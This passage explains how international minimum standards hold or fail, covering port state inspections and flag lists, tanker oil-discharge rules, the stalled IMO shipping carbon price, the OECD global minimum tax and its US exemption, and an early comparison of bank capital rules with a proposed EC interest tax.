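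The inspector starts with the ship's papers. A ship from a member state would have certificates under the conventions, and if they were in order and nothing looked wrong, she might stop there. This ship has none, so she has to examine the ship itself. She finds that several fire doors do not close and the emergency fire pump does not start. The port authority detains the ship until the owner has made the repairs.

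Inspectors can detain a ship without a trial or help from the flag state. The owner pays for the repairs and the berth and earns nothing until the ship leaves, so the owner loses more the longer the ship is held. The inspector enters the result in THETIS, a shared database, where officials in Marseille or Gdansk can see it before the ship calls there. If a ship is detained repeatedly, the members can ban it from all their ports, as they did 19 times in 2025.

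### How a flag gets a bad name

The detention also counts against the flag. As Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* explains, the organisation rates every flag whose ships had at least 30 inspections over three years. It compares the flag's detentions with the number that a detention rate of 7 percent would produce, and leaves a margin for chance. For a flag with *N* inspections, the two limits are:

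0.07 × *N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with fewer detentions than the lower limit goes on the white list, one with more than the upper limit goes on the black list, and those in between go on the grey list. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections. A 7 percent detention rate would have meant 401 detentions, and the limits on either side of that were 369 and 433. Panama had 338 detentions, so it went on the white list. The figures below are from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

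| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three big open registries are all on the white list, so a flag of convenience is not necessarily a bad flag. But the 7 percent standard is generous. Inspectors detained about 4 percent of ships across all the flags on the three lists, so Panama did worse than average and still passed. Black-list flags accounted for 5 percent of inspections but 20 percent of detentions.

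A place on the white list is worth money because it helps a ship qualify for fewer inspections. Panama had drawn criticism for registering substandard ships and tankers that evade sanctions. According to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"*, Panama's government made a concerted effort to purge the registry, which now advertises its improved figures. The lists give registries a reason to improve, much as the Basel ratio did for banks. But a registry can instead serve owners whom the better flags have thrown out, as several flags on the black list seem to do.

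### Ballast tanks and oil slicks

*Regime Design Matters*, a 1994 paper by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, is the best-known comparison of what such inspections can and cannot enforce. It concerns oil that tankers used to release on purpose. After delivering its cargo, a tanker filled some of its empty tanks with seawater to stay stable on the way back. The water mixed with the remaining oil, and the crew pumped the mixture into the sea before loading again.

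Governments first tried to limit the discharge of oil. Under rules they agreed in 1969, a tanker could release at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on each return voyage, or 10 tonnes for a tanker that carried 150,000 tonnes. Crews pumped out their tanks far from land, often at night. Even if an aircraft spotted a slick, the authorities had to show which ship had left it and then hope that its flag state would prosecute. Mitchell found that violations were common. In the 1970s, oil companies sharply cut the discharge from their own tankers but still exceeded the limit. Independent operators, who ran most of the fleet, hardly cut theirs at all.

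In 1978 governments added equipment requirements for tankers. Large new ones had to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil, and many tankers also needed a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Inspectors could check for both in port. By the end of 1991, between 94 and 98 percent of the large tankers in Mitchell's data had the equipment required for their age.

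The two rules applied to the same industry and many of the same owners, and were meant to keep the same oil out of the sea, so they make a better comparison than most in the study of treaties. Cost does not explain the difference either, since owners installed separate ballast tanks even though these added millions to the price of a tanker and left less room for cargo. Mitchell attributes this partly to shipbuilders, classification societies and insurers, because an owner who wanted an illegal tanker would have needed all of them to cooperate.

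But crews can bypass some of the required equipment, such as the device that filters oil from waste water, whereas separate ballast tanks work without any effort by the crew. Engineers on the Caribbean Princess, a cruise ship under the flag of Bermuda, bypassed the filter for years with what sailors call a "magic pipe" and falsified the logbook. Routine inspections had not revealed the fraud when a newly hired engineer reported it in 2013. The company agreed in 2016 to pay a 40 million dollar penalty.

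A rule that an official must be able to overrule an AI system resembles the tank requirement, because an inspector can check whether the software allows this. A rule that the official must really consider each case is more like the discharge limit.

### Do inspections prevent accidents?

Showing that port state control makes ships safer is harder than showing that it gets equipment installed. In *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, Knapp (2007) combined data on 183,000 inspections by several regional regimes with data on 11,000 casualties, the industry's term for accidents. Inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of a very serious casualty, such as the loss of the ship or of a life, but Knapp could not measure an effect on serious or less serious ones.

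The effect appears only for very serious casualties, which are the most important category. This may be because the records of them are probably more complete, since owners have reason to keep quiet about a minor accident but cannot easily hide a sinking. Inspectors also choose ships that look risky, so it is hard to separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for it. The study does not support the claim that port state control has made shipping safer in general.

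The detention rate is no better as a measure of success, because its rise since 2015 may mean that ships have become worse or that inspectors have become better at choosing which ones to board. The rate was 3.4 percent in the inspections of 2014 and 2015 that Graziano and colleagues studied. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports rates of 3.81 percent for 2023 and 4.03 percent for 2024. In 2025, members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections and detained 688 ships, or 4.18 percent, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance*.

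### The inspectors differ too

Graziano and colleagues examined 32,206 inspections by 25 countries that follow the same EU directive. In one country, inspectors found at least one fault on 69 percent of the ships they boarded, and in another on 20 percent. Detention rates ranged from zero in two countries to 11.8 percent in another.

Some countries receive older and shabbier ships, so the researchers compared ships of the same type, age and flag that had undergone the same type of inspection. Large differences between countries remained. Compared with the benchmark country, a similar ship's chance of detention was 6.1 percentage points higher in one country and 4.8 points lower in another. But the country of inspection explained only about 6 percent of the variation in whether inspectors found a fault, much less than the ship's own characteristics did.

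Staffing may be part of the explanation, since each country decides how many inspectors to send. Lone inspectors detained 1.7 percent of the ships they boarded, pairs 4.3 percent and larger teams 13.8 percent. The gap was just as wide after the researchers allowed for the type of ship and inspection. Larger teams may detain more ships because they have time to look more closely, or because authorities send them to ships they already suspect. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations.

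Such differences can decide whether an owner profits from neglecting a ship. Suppose skipping repairs saves 100,000 euros and a detention costs 500,000. Skipping them is profitable unless the chance of detention is higher than 20 percent. If the chance is 30 percent in one port and 10 percent in another, the owner can skip the repairs and send the ship to the second. Researchers call this "port-shopping". It moves the race to the bottom from the registries to the ports, since a port that inspects lightly may attract traffic. The EU's directive was supposed to prevent this by making the Paris MoU's voluntary procedures binding, but it let each country decide the size of its inspection team.

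The gap between regions looks even wider. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives a detention rate of 0.85 percent across 8,999 examinations, about a fifth of the European rate. This may be partly because better ships sail to the United States or because the Coast Guard detains ships on different grounds.

### What inspectors do not see

An inspector may have a few hours on board and mostly checks what is visible. In 2025, according to the Paris MoU, fire safety accounted for 16.8 percent of the faults that inspectors recorded, and fire doors alone for 3.1 percent. Faults in the company's safety management system accounted for 4.5 percent. Inspectors also check employment contracts, but they cannot easily find out whether the crew got the rest hours recorded in the log or who really owns the ship. Registries can keep competing on these matters, and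 on taxes and secrecy, without losing their place on the white list.

The "shadow fleet" consists of mostly old tankers that carry oil for Russia, Iran and other countries under sanctions, often with hidden owners and doubtful insurance. It grew quickly after Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022. A tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India can pass along the coasts of Europe without entering a European port, so European port inspectors have no chance to detain it.

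In December 2024, the Eagle S, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, was carrying cargo from Russia to Egypt when a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed. Finnish authorities suspected that the ship had dragged its anchor across the cable, and made it enter Finnish waters. Inspectors then found 32 faults and detained it. They would not have boarded it on that voyage if the cable had not failed. EU sanctions make such inspections slightly less likely, because they bar listed tankers from the ports where EU inspectors could board them.

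Some of these ships fly false flags, with forged papers from a state that never registered them or from a registry that does not exist. Maritime Professional reports that the Paris MoU's committee discussed the growing number of such ships in May 2026 and is preparing guidance for inspectors. A false flag exposes a ship to boarding, since warships may board a ship that has no nationality, but a navy has to be willing to do it. Port state control was designed for owners who want to trade with respectable ports as cheaply as they can, and it has much less effect on owners who can do without those ports.

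### The carbon price that did not reach a vote

Port inspectors can enforce only the rules that governments have adopted. In April 2025 governments at the IMO approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy a ship uses. Each ship would have a strict target and a looser one, both tightening every year. It would pay 100 dollars for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and 380 dollars for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

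The framework was to become part of MARPOL, so the outsider clause would have applied. A government that disliked the carbon price could not have protected its ships by staying out, because every member would have applied the same requirements to them in its ports. The United States therefore had a reason to stop the rule from being adopted.

The IMO called a special session in October 2025 to adopt the framework. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine diplomats about the American campaign against it for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. An Asian ambassador heard that his country's sailors would be barred from going ashore in American ports, and Caribbean diplomats heard that they might lose the right to enter the United States. The diplomats also said that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had personally called officials in several countries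 to threaten financial penalties. The administration denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. A week before the expected vote, it had publicly announced visa restrictions, fees and penalties for governments that supported the framework.

On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed delaying the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). S&P Global reported that China, India and Panama, which had supported the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus and Japan moved from support to abstention.

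Nobody disputes that Washington applied pressure, but its effect on the result is an inference. The motion would have failed on a tie if four of the 57 had voted the other way, so pressure on a few governments could have decided it. But some governments had reservations of their own, and a State Department official argued that American and Saudi opposition made it easier for them to vote as they wished. The framework might have failed even without the delay, because adoption required two thirds of the MARPOL members voting. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can also overturn such a decision afterwards by objecting in writing.

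That rule favours the open registries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have well over a third of the world's tonnage, so the states that compete hardest for shipowners have great influence over which rules take effect. In April 2026 all three signed a joint statement, the Liberian Registry's *Maritime Coalition Representing Half the World's Fleet Calls for Consensus*, urging governments to consider alternatives to the framework. According to S&P Global, Argentina, Liberia and Panama wanted a fuel standard that would raise no revenue, and the United States wanted to scrap the framework altogether.

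The registries may have been protecting their customers, but they also had reason to worry about the US government. Laura DiBella, who chairs the Federal Maritime Commission, the US agency that oversees ocean trade, met more than 20 delegations during the spring talks. In *Chairman DiBella's Statement on IMO Consideration of Alternatives to Net Zero Framework*, she drew attention to the commission's power to monitor flag states whose rules harm shipping conditions in American trade. A registry that enforced the carbon price could therefore attract American scrutiny for being too strict.

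When it postponed the decision, the IMO (2025) announced that the special session would resume in 12 months, but it did not. Governments met in London in the first week of December 2026 but did not vote. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make later work on the details harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The United States still rejected any carbon levy and proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel (MarineLink, 2026, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*).

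The meeting did approve the outline of a weaker text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), a single target would replace the two at first, and the outline does not specify how strict it would be. Companies whose ships miss the target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might profit from the investment. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Even this text may not win a majority when talks resume in April. Carbon Brief reports that most governments, including China's, still back the original framework, but DiBella says its supporters are a minority.

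In the Basel talks, the threat of losing access to the American market had pushed governments towards a minimum standard. This time Washington used the same threat against governments that supported one. A minimum standard that depends on market access therefore needs the largest markets to support it, or at least not actively oppose it.

Not all shipping companies want the rule to disappear. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that 107 shipping organisations asked governments before the December meeting to agree on a workable global framework. They fear a patchwork of regional rules, part of which already exists. Since 2024 the EU has charged large ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, whatever flag they fly. The United States wants any future agreement to rule out regional carbon charges too, according to S&P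 Global.

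## How does the global minimum tax work, and what is left of it after the US exemption?

A multinational can move its profits to another country more easily than a shipowner can change flags. Suppose a drug company transfers a patent to its subsidiary in Bermuda, and its French subsidiary pays the Bermudan one to use it. The payment lowers the profit that France can tax and raises the profit in Bermuda, which until recently had no corporate tax. The company does not have to move any laboratories or employees. A small state with a low tax rate can therefore attract profits far out of proportion to its economy, which puts pressure on larger states to cut their own rates to keep profits from leaving.

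In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. They negotiated it through the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, in a wider forum called the Inclusive Framework. The minimum tax is called Pillar Two because it was the second part of a larger deal. According to International Tax Review's *This week in tax*, American support did much to secure the agreement. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that it would limit tax competition without eliminating it.

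As Regfollower, a tax news service, summarises the terms, each member country decides whether to adopt the minimum tax rules. Those that do must follow the common text, and every member accepts that others may apply them. The tax depends on that acceptance, which lets other countries tax profits that a low-tax member has left untaxed.

### Who collects the missing 8?

Suppose a German group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. The rules exclude part of this profit from the top-up tax, based on the group's payroll and the value of its buildings and machines in that country, so that the charge falls mainly on profits with little activity behind them. If the exclusion is 20, the top-up is:

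(15% − 5%) × (100 − 20) = 8

The group has already paid 5, so its total tax is 13. Different countries may collect the 8, in a fixed order.

| Order | Who may charge the top-up | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host country, where the group earned the profit | Qualified domestic minimum top-up tax |
| 2 | The parent's country, here Germany | Income Inclusion Rule |
| 3 | Other countries where the group operates | Undertaxed Profits Rule |

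If the host does not charge the 8, Germany can. If Germany has no rule for doing so, other countries that have adopted the backstop, such as France, can charge the group's subsidiaries in their territory and share the money. The group pays 13 in each case, so a host that stays out gives up 8 in revenue without becoming more attractive to the group.

Host countries did not always have the first right to charge the top-up tax. *Pillar 2*, a policy brief by Devereux, Vella and Wardell-Burrus from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, explains that adding the host top-up effectively changed the charging order, and with it which countries get the money. The three later analysed the incentives in a longer article. A host does not have to wait for rival hosts to join. If Germany applies its charge, Jersey can introduce a top-up even if Guernsey has not, because a German group would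 pay the same on either island.

That reasoning holds only if some large countries go first. If no parent country and no backstop would collect the 8, a host that charged it alone would drive groups away. In a separate paper, Devereux argues that the agreement gives large headquarters countries enough reason to adopt the rules, and that hosts then have a reason to follow. In the terms of the earlier game, the top-up removes the reward for loosening, and the state that collects it earns money by doing so, unlike a port that detains a ship.

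In *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (2024), the law professor Wei Cui is more sceptical and calls the backstop's enforcement power "illusory". A country using the backstop has to tax a local subsidiary for profits that another part of the group earned elsewhere, perhaps in a country whose government objects. The parent-country charge is easier to defend because governments have long taxed some foreign profits of their own companies.

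### How far a host can still undercut

A low rate is still worth something under the minimum. The table shows what the group would pay on the same 100 of profit if the host changed its ordinary rate and the exclusion stayed at 20.

| Host's ordinary rate | Ordinary tax | Top-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 0% | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Before the minimum, cutting the rate from 15 percent to zero would have saved the group 15. It now saves 3. The saving is larger for a group with more staff and machinery in the country. If the exclusion were 50, the total tax at a zero rate would be 7.5. The 15 percent minimum therefore limits competition for factories less than it limits competition for patents.

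The floor would have been firmer if negotiators had calculated the group's tax rate by dividing its tax by the 80 of profit left after the exclusion, instead of by the full 100. The group would then owe 12 whether the host's rate was 10 percent, 5 percent or zero. Countries would have kept their full incentive to compete down to that level but would have had effectively none to go below it, as the Oxford centre explains in *More on Pillar 2 and Tax Competition*.

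### Tax havens with a 15 percent tax

Estimates of how many countries have adopted the rules depend on what is counted. Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that more than 60 countries and territories had adopted them. The OECD's official record, which lists only laws that have completed a qualification process, was shorter. By May it listed 44 parent-country charges and 50 host top-ups, according to Regfollower, with the top-ups of the Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman among the latest added.

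Several of the adopters used to offer multinationals a zero rate. Bermuda, Jersey and Guernsey introduced a 15 percent tax on large groups from 2025, and *UAE's top-up tax on large multinational companies is given 'transitional qualified status'* (Nagraj, 2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates did the same. But Guernsey's standard company rate is still zero, according to PwC's *Guernsey, Channel Islands*, so a group below the €750 million threshold can still pay nothing there. The theoretical model in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) predicts that havens will charge large multinationals the minimum rate and smaller ones less.

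Some hosts are earning a good deal from the change. Ireland expects €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 percent of multinational companies were leaving the island because of the tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes that interview and also the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, who thinks the test should be whether multinationals pay more overall and have less reason to shift their profits, rather than how much revenue havens collect.

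### What the first year's accounts show

The best evidence on how much more tax multinationals pay is *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper of July 2026. It compares multinationals with revenue just above €750 million to those just below, before and after the tax began in 2024. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so if their tax rates diverge after 2024, the minimum tax is the likely reason.

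The effective tax rate of companies above the threshold rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to those below it, a figure cited in Michel's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026). The increase was larger for groups more likely to have engaged in tax planning, according to Cayman Independent's *Overstating the offshore 'tax problem'* (2026), an opinion piece critical of international tax initiatives. This is what one would expect if the tax works as intended. The OECD found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

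The OECD's figures for revenue are harder to interpret, partly because they have changed so much.

| When the OECD published it | Extra revenue per year | Share of world corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023, forecast | $220 billion | 9% |
| January 2024, forecast | $155–192 billion | 6.5–8.1% |
| July 2026, forecast including the US exemption | not given here | 3.2–5.4% |
| July 2026, estimate for 2024 from company accounts | €79–109 billion | 2.4–3.4% |

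Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the latest estimate is about a third of the 2023 forecast. That is right as a share of tax revenue, but in dollars it is nearer half. He blames old data that overstated profit shifting, and forecasts that assumed almost every country would join. Part of the gap reflects timing, because the forecasts describe a mature system and 2024 was its first year, before Jersey, Guernsey, Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates had begun to charge the tax. The first-year figure is also less certain than the change in tax rates, because the OECD measured that change among companies near the threshold, and the largest multinationals, which have far more profit, may have responded differently.

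Independent estimates do not settle the matter, because they measure different things. Bachas and colleagues (2024) found that the top-up would raise only a quarter as much as a simple 15 percent domestic minimum on the largest 1 percent of firms, because the international rules have generous deductions and cover fewer companies. *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (2025), which uses Slovak company tax records, estimates that top-up taxes would account for only 45 percent of Slovakia's extra revenue, or €53 million. The rest would come from its existing corporate tax, which suggests that top-up receipts alone would miss much of the minimum's effect.

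The evidence on profit shifting is still a forecast. OECD (2026) expects the minimum tax to reduce profit shifting by 22.6 to 44.6 percent and to narrow the differences between countries' effective tax rates by 19 to 25 percent. An earlier OECD estimate, reported in World Commerce Review's *How the GMT changes the taxation of MNEs*, put the narrowing at around 30 percent. The US exemption may partly explain the lower estimate, but the OECD also updated its data and model. The study of company accounts covered tax rates, investment and jobs, so it could not show whether groups had moved profits out of tax havens.

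One year is also too short to judge the effect on investment, which companies plan years ahead. Michel uses other economists' estimates of how investment responds to tax to calculate that the rise of 1.7 points would eventually reduce investment by about 8 percent. This assumes companies will respond to this tax as they did to others, even though the exclusion exempts much of the profit earned from factories and payroll. Companies may also avoid the tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reported in April that some were restructuring and sidestepping the spirit of the rules.

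### From low rates to refundable credits

A government that can no longer offer a very low rate can give money back in other ways, and the formula treats some of them much more favorably. Suppose the host taxes the group's 100 at 15 percent and wants to return 10 of the 15.

If the host cuts the group's tax from 15 to 5, the group's rate falls to 5 percent and it owes a top-up of 8. It pays 13 in total, so it keeps only 2 of the 10 the host gave up. The host can instead give a refundable credit of 10, which is paid in cash if the group owes too little tax to use it. Under the rules, such a credit counts as extra income, like a grant, and does not reduce the tax figure. The group then has income of 110 and tax of 15, a rate of 13.6 percent. Its top-up is about 1.4 percent of 90, or 1.2, so it keeps 8.8 of the 10.

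The Tax Foundation's *Pillar Two Unintended Consequences* predicted that countries would compete to offer the highest subsidies instead of the lowest tax rates. This would be less harmful in one respect, because many tax credits reward a company only for doing research or production in the country, whereas a low rate also rewards it for moving a patent there on paper. But subsidies can cost a treasury as much as low taxes, and a government with little money will find it hard to pay cash before it sees any benefit.

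Governments widened this route in January 2026, when they agreed on special treatment for incentives based on what a company spends or produces. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, any top-up tax from a qualifying incentive now counts as zero. In the example, the group could keep the whole 10, whether or not the credit was refundable. The incentive must be generally available, and Regfollower notes that the allowance depends on how much real activity the group has in the country. Even so, the countries that set the minimum have now agreed to let states use these incentives to tax a group at less than 15 percent.

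### How the United States won its exemption

Congress never adopted the rules that the Biden administration had helped to negotiate. The United States had had a minimum tax on companies' foreign profits since 2017, but it was weaker than the international one. Under the backstop, other countries could therefore tax the subsidiaries of American groups on profits that Washington had undertaxed, including profits earned in the United States.

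In 2025 Republicans in Congress responded by proposing a retaliatory tax, section 899 of their budget bill, which would have raised American taxes on companies and investors from countries that used the backstop or taxed digital services. In June the other members of the G7 group of large rich economies agreed to exempt American-owned groups from both the parent-country charge and the backstop, and Congress dropped section 899 (Tax Foundation, *Global Tax Agreement*). Cormann welcomed the G7's statement the same day as a "breakthrough" (OECD 2025).

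This episode partly answers Cui. Republicans would have had little reason to retaliate against a charge they thought was powerless. But the prospect of paying it did not persuade the United States to adopt the international rules, and other governments gave it up when Washington threatened their companies.

The G7 could not change the rules alone. On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed to the "side-by-side package". The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* sets out its main terms. Groups headquartered in a country with an eligible tax system are exempt from the parent-country charge and the backstop elsewhere. Host top-ups are unaffected. A narrower exemption protects only the profits a group earns in its home country, and only from the backstop.

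To qualify for the full exemption, a country must have minimum taxes on both domestic and foreign income and give companies credit for the top-up taxes they pay in host countries. The United States is the only country to qualify so far, according to KPMG (2026). Others can ask to be assessed in 2027 and 2028. American groups remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025, as EY (2026) notes, so the exemption began with the 2026 tax year.

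According to a summary by the trade association MSCI, the US Treasury announced that American companies would face only American global minimum taxes. That is misleading, because an American group with profits in Ireland or Jersey still has to pay the top-up tax there.

### Has the exemption hollowed out the minimum?

Suppose an American group and a German group each earn 100 in the country with a 5 percent rate. If that country charges the top-up, each group pays 13. If it does not, Germany collects 8 from the German group, but neither Germany nor France may collect it from the American group.

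Whether the United States collects anything depends on the American group's other foreign profits. Milin and Georges explain in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the American tax has a rate of 12.6 to 14 percent and applies to all of a company's foreign income together, whereas the international minimum applies to each country separately. If the group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 percent and another 100 in a country that taxes it at 25 percent, it has paid 30 on 200, an average of 15 percent. It would generally owe the United States nothing more, even though its profit in the low-tax country was taxed at only 5 percent.

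A low-tax host can therefore attract American groups again by not charging them the top-up. If it repealed the top-up for everyone, Germany would collect the 8 from German groups instead. A host would do better to charge only the groups that would otherwise pay another country, and to exempt American ones. Barbados has a similar conditional tax. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Inclusive Framework has promised further work to ensure that conditional top-ups do not count towards the minimum. If it succeeds, Germany could charge its group the 8 even after Barbados had done so, which would give the group a reason to avoid Barbados. The outcome of this work may affect the minimum tax more than the exemption's headline terms do.

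Hosts have so far shown little sign of abandoning their top-ups. The Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman completed the OECD's qualification process after the exemption was agreed, though they had passed their laws before it. Ireland's forecast of €5 billion came eleven months after the package. A finance ministry that has started to receive this money will be reluctant to give it up. The requirement that the United States credit host top-ups also helps hosts keep them, because a group that would owe American tax on the profit anyway can set the host's charge against that tax.

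Milin and Georges, writing for the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance, conclude that the deal has lowered the floor but not removed it. They would have preferred Congress to meet the international standard, but they think the deal is better than abandoning the tax or provoking American retaliation. Michel, on the opposite side of the argument, takes a similar view of the damage. He notes that the OECD's study found smaller effects on American groups than on the full sample, and infers that exempting them has not materially weakened the tax. That inference is shaky because a temporary safe harbour shielded most American companies from much of the regime in 2024, so the study cannot show what they would have paid once it ended.

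Michel also argues that countries never needed a coordinated system, because tax rates rose most among corporate groups whose own country applied the parent-country charge. Each country could have introduced that charge by itself, as the United States did in 2017. But a government acting alone has to worry that its companies will lose out to foreign competitors or move their headquarters, and the American tax was softer and came from the country with the largest market. It is hard to say how many other countries would have introduced the charge without an agreement.

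The exemption could spread. If the United States offers a lighter regime than Germany, German groups have a reason to ask for the same treatment or, in extreme cases, to move their parent company. The countries have agreed to finish a review by 2029 and to address any substantial risk to fair competition or rise in profit shifting. The United States could also lose its eligible status if it weakened its own taxes. Milin and Georges say that cutting the corporate rate below 20 percent could trigger this, and warn that the Treasury is already softening the domestic minimum tax on which eligibility depends. But the review carries no penalty, and the governments conducting it already gave way to an American threat in 2025.

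### What poorer states stand to gain

The package was supposed to reassure developing countries. In the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, its negotiators promised to protect the first right of every country, "particularly developing countries", to tax income earned there, and to keep host top-ups as a primary mechanism. The exemption makes this right more important for a poor country that hosts an American mine or factory. If the country doesn't legislate its own top-up, no other country's will apply to the American group, so the country no longer faces the outside pressure that made a tax holiday pointless.

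Poorer states had reservations from the start. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka declined to join the agreement in October 2021, and African governments later led a campaign for a tax convention under the United Nations, where they have more votes than at the OECD. Kenya has since introduced a host top-up, as one would expect from the Oxford analysis, because a country that dislikes the agreement can still prefer to collect the tax itself.

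The new treatment of incentives adds to these complaints. Milin and Georges expect it to benefit mainly rich countries, where higher wages and more factories allow more relief. A country that used to attract investors with a tax holiday, which costs nothing until the investor makes a profit, may now have to compete with research credits from much wealthier governments. Bachas and colleagues also found that more than a quarter of the largest firms paid an effective rate below 15 percent in countries whose official rates were all above it. For such countries, a domestic minimum without the exclusions could raise several times as much as the international top-up, but a government that introduced one alone would again have to worry about losing investment to its neighbours.

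## Why did some minimum standards hold while others failed?

Governments had tried to stop undercutting each other's taxes before the 15 percent minimum. In 1989 the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, considered a common tax on savers' interest and gave up within months. The Basel group had adopted its capital standard the year before. Genschel and Plümper compared the two because one might expect the opposite results. The EC could pass binding laws, whereas the central bankers had to trust each other to carry out what they had agreed. Otherwise the two bodies were much alike. Each had about a dozen members, needed unanimity and left out some rival financial centres, such as Singapore in Basel's case and Switzerland in the EC's. The strength of the institution therefore cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

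### The interest tax that Europe could not agree on

In June 1988 the EC agreed to let money move freely between its members. France and Italy feared that savers would move their deposits to countries that did not tax interest, so the EC also asked the European Commission for a remedy. In February 1989 the Commission proposed a common 15 percent withholding tax on interest, which the bank or borrower would deduct before paying the saver. A saver who earned 100 in interest would receive 85 and have no chance to hide the income. Several members already had such a tax, at widely differing rates, but Luxembourg had none.

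Britain saw no need for coordination. Luxembourg argued that the tax would drive money out of Europe and that any agreement should include the big financial centres elsewhere. The Dutch wanted to deal with tax evasion but preferred to have banks report savers' interest to the tax authorities.

Germany's position decided whether the EC would adopt a common withholding tax. Germany had introduced its own in January 1989, which made it a strong supporter of the proposal. But German savers had started moving their money abroad as soon as they heard about the German tax, and a record amount left the country in 1988. Interest rates in Germany rose, which made borrowing more expensive for the government. In April 1989 it decided to abolish the tax, and in May the EC's finance ministers dropped the common plan.

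The pressure on other members continued. Belgium's 1990 cut from 25 to 10 percent was still costing it 0.6 percent of GDP in the fifth year. The Belgian government asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to suggest rules of conduct for tax policy, but the IMF refused. In 1991 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the state was doing too little to stop tax fraud on interest income, and Germany changed its mind again. Its new 30 percent tax took effect in January 1993 but raised DM 11 billion that year instead of the projected DM 24 billion, because savers moved their money to Luxembourg. Belgium and Germany then revived the plan for a common tax, and Britain and Luxembourg blocked it again.

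### How many states have to go first?

A large group of states leaves few outsiders to undercut it, but its members want different things. Genschel and Plümper argue that an agreement has to start with a group large enough to gain even if everyone else stays out, and small enough to agree. They call the smallest such group *k*. A state that can gain by adopting a strict rule alone needs no agreement, and other states may then adopt the rule too, through the California effect.

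Agreement among the United States, Britain and Japan was enough for a minimum standard on bank capital to hold. International lending depends on expertise and a ready supply of funds, which are concentrated in a few cities, and no large bank could leave New York, London and Tokyo all at once. Taking deposits requires much less, and a saver in Munich could use a bank in Luxembourg, Zurich or Jersey almost equally well, so even an agreement among all EC members might have covered too few countries.

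The number of states that join later depends on how each new member changes what the rest get by joining or staying out. In an invented example with ten states, if *m* other states have the capital rule, a state gets 1 + 0.5*m* by adopting it and 2 + 0.2*m* by staying out. For the interest tax, the figures are 1 + 0.15*m* for adopting and 2 + 0.3*m* for staying out.

| Other states with the rule | Bank capital: adopt | Bank capital: stay out | Interest tax: adopt | Interest tax: stay out |
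|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.05 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.35 | 4.7 |

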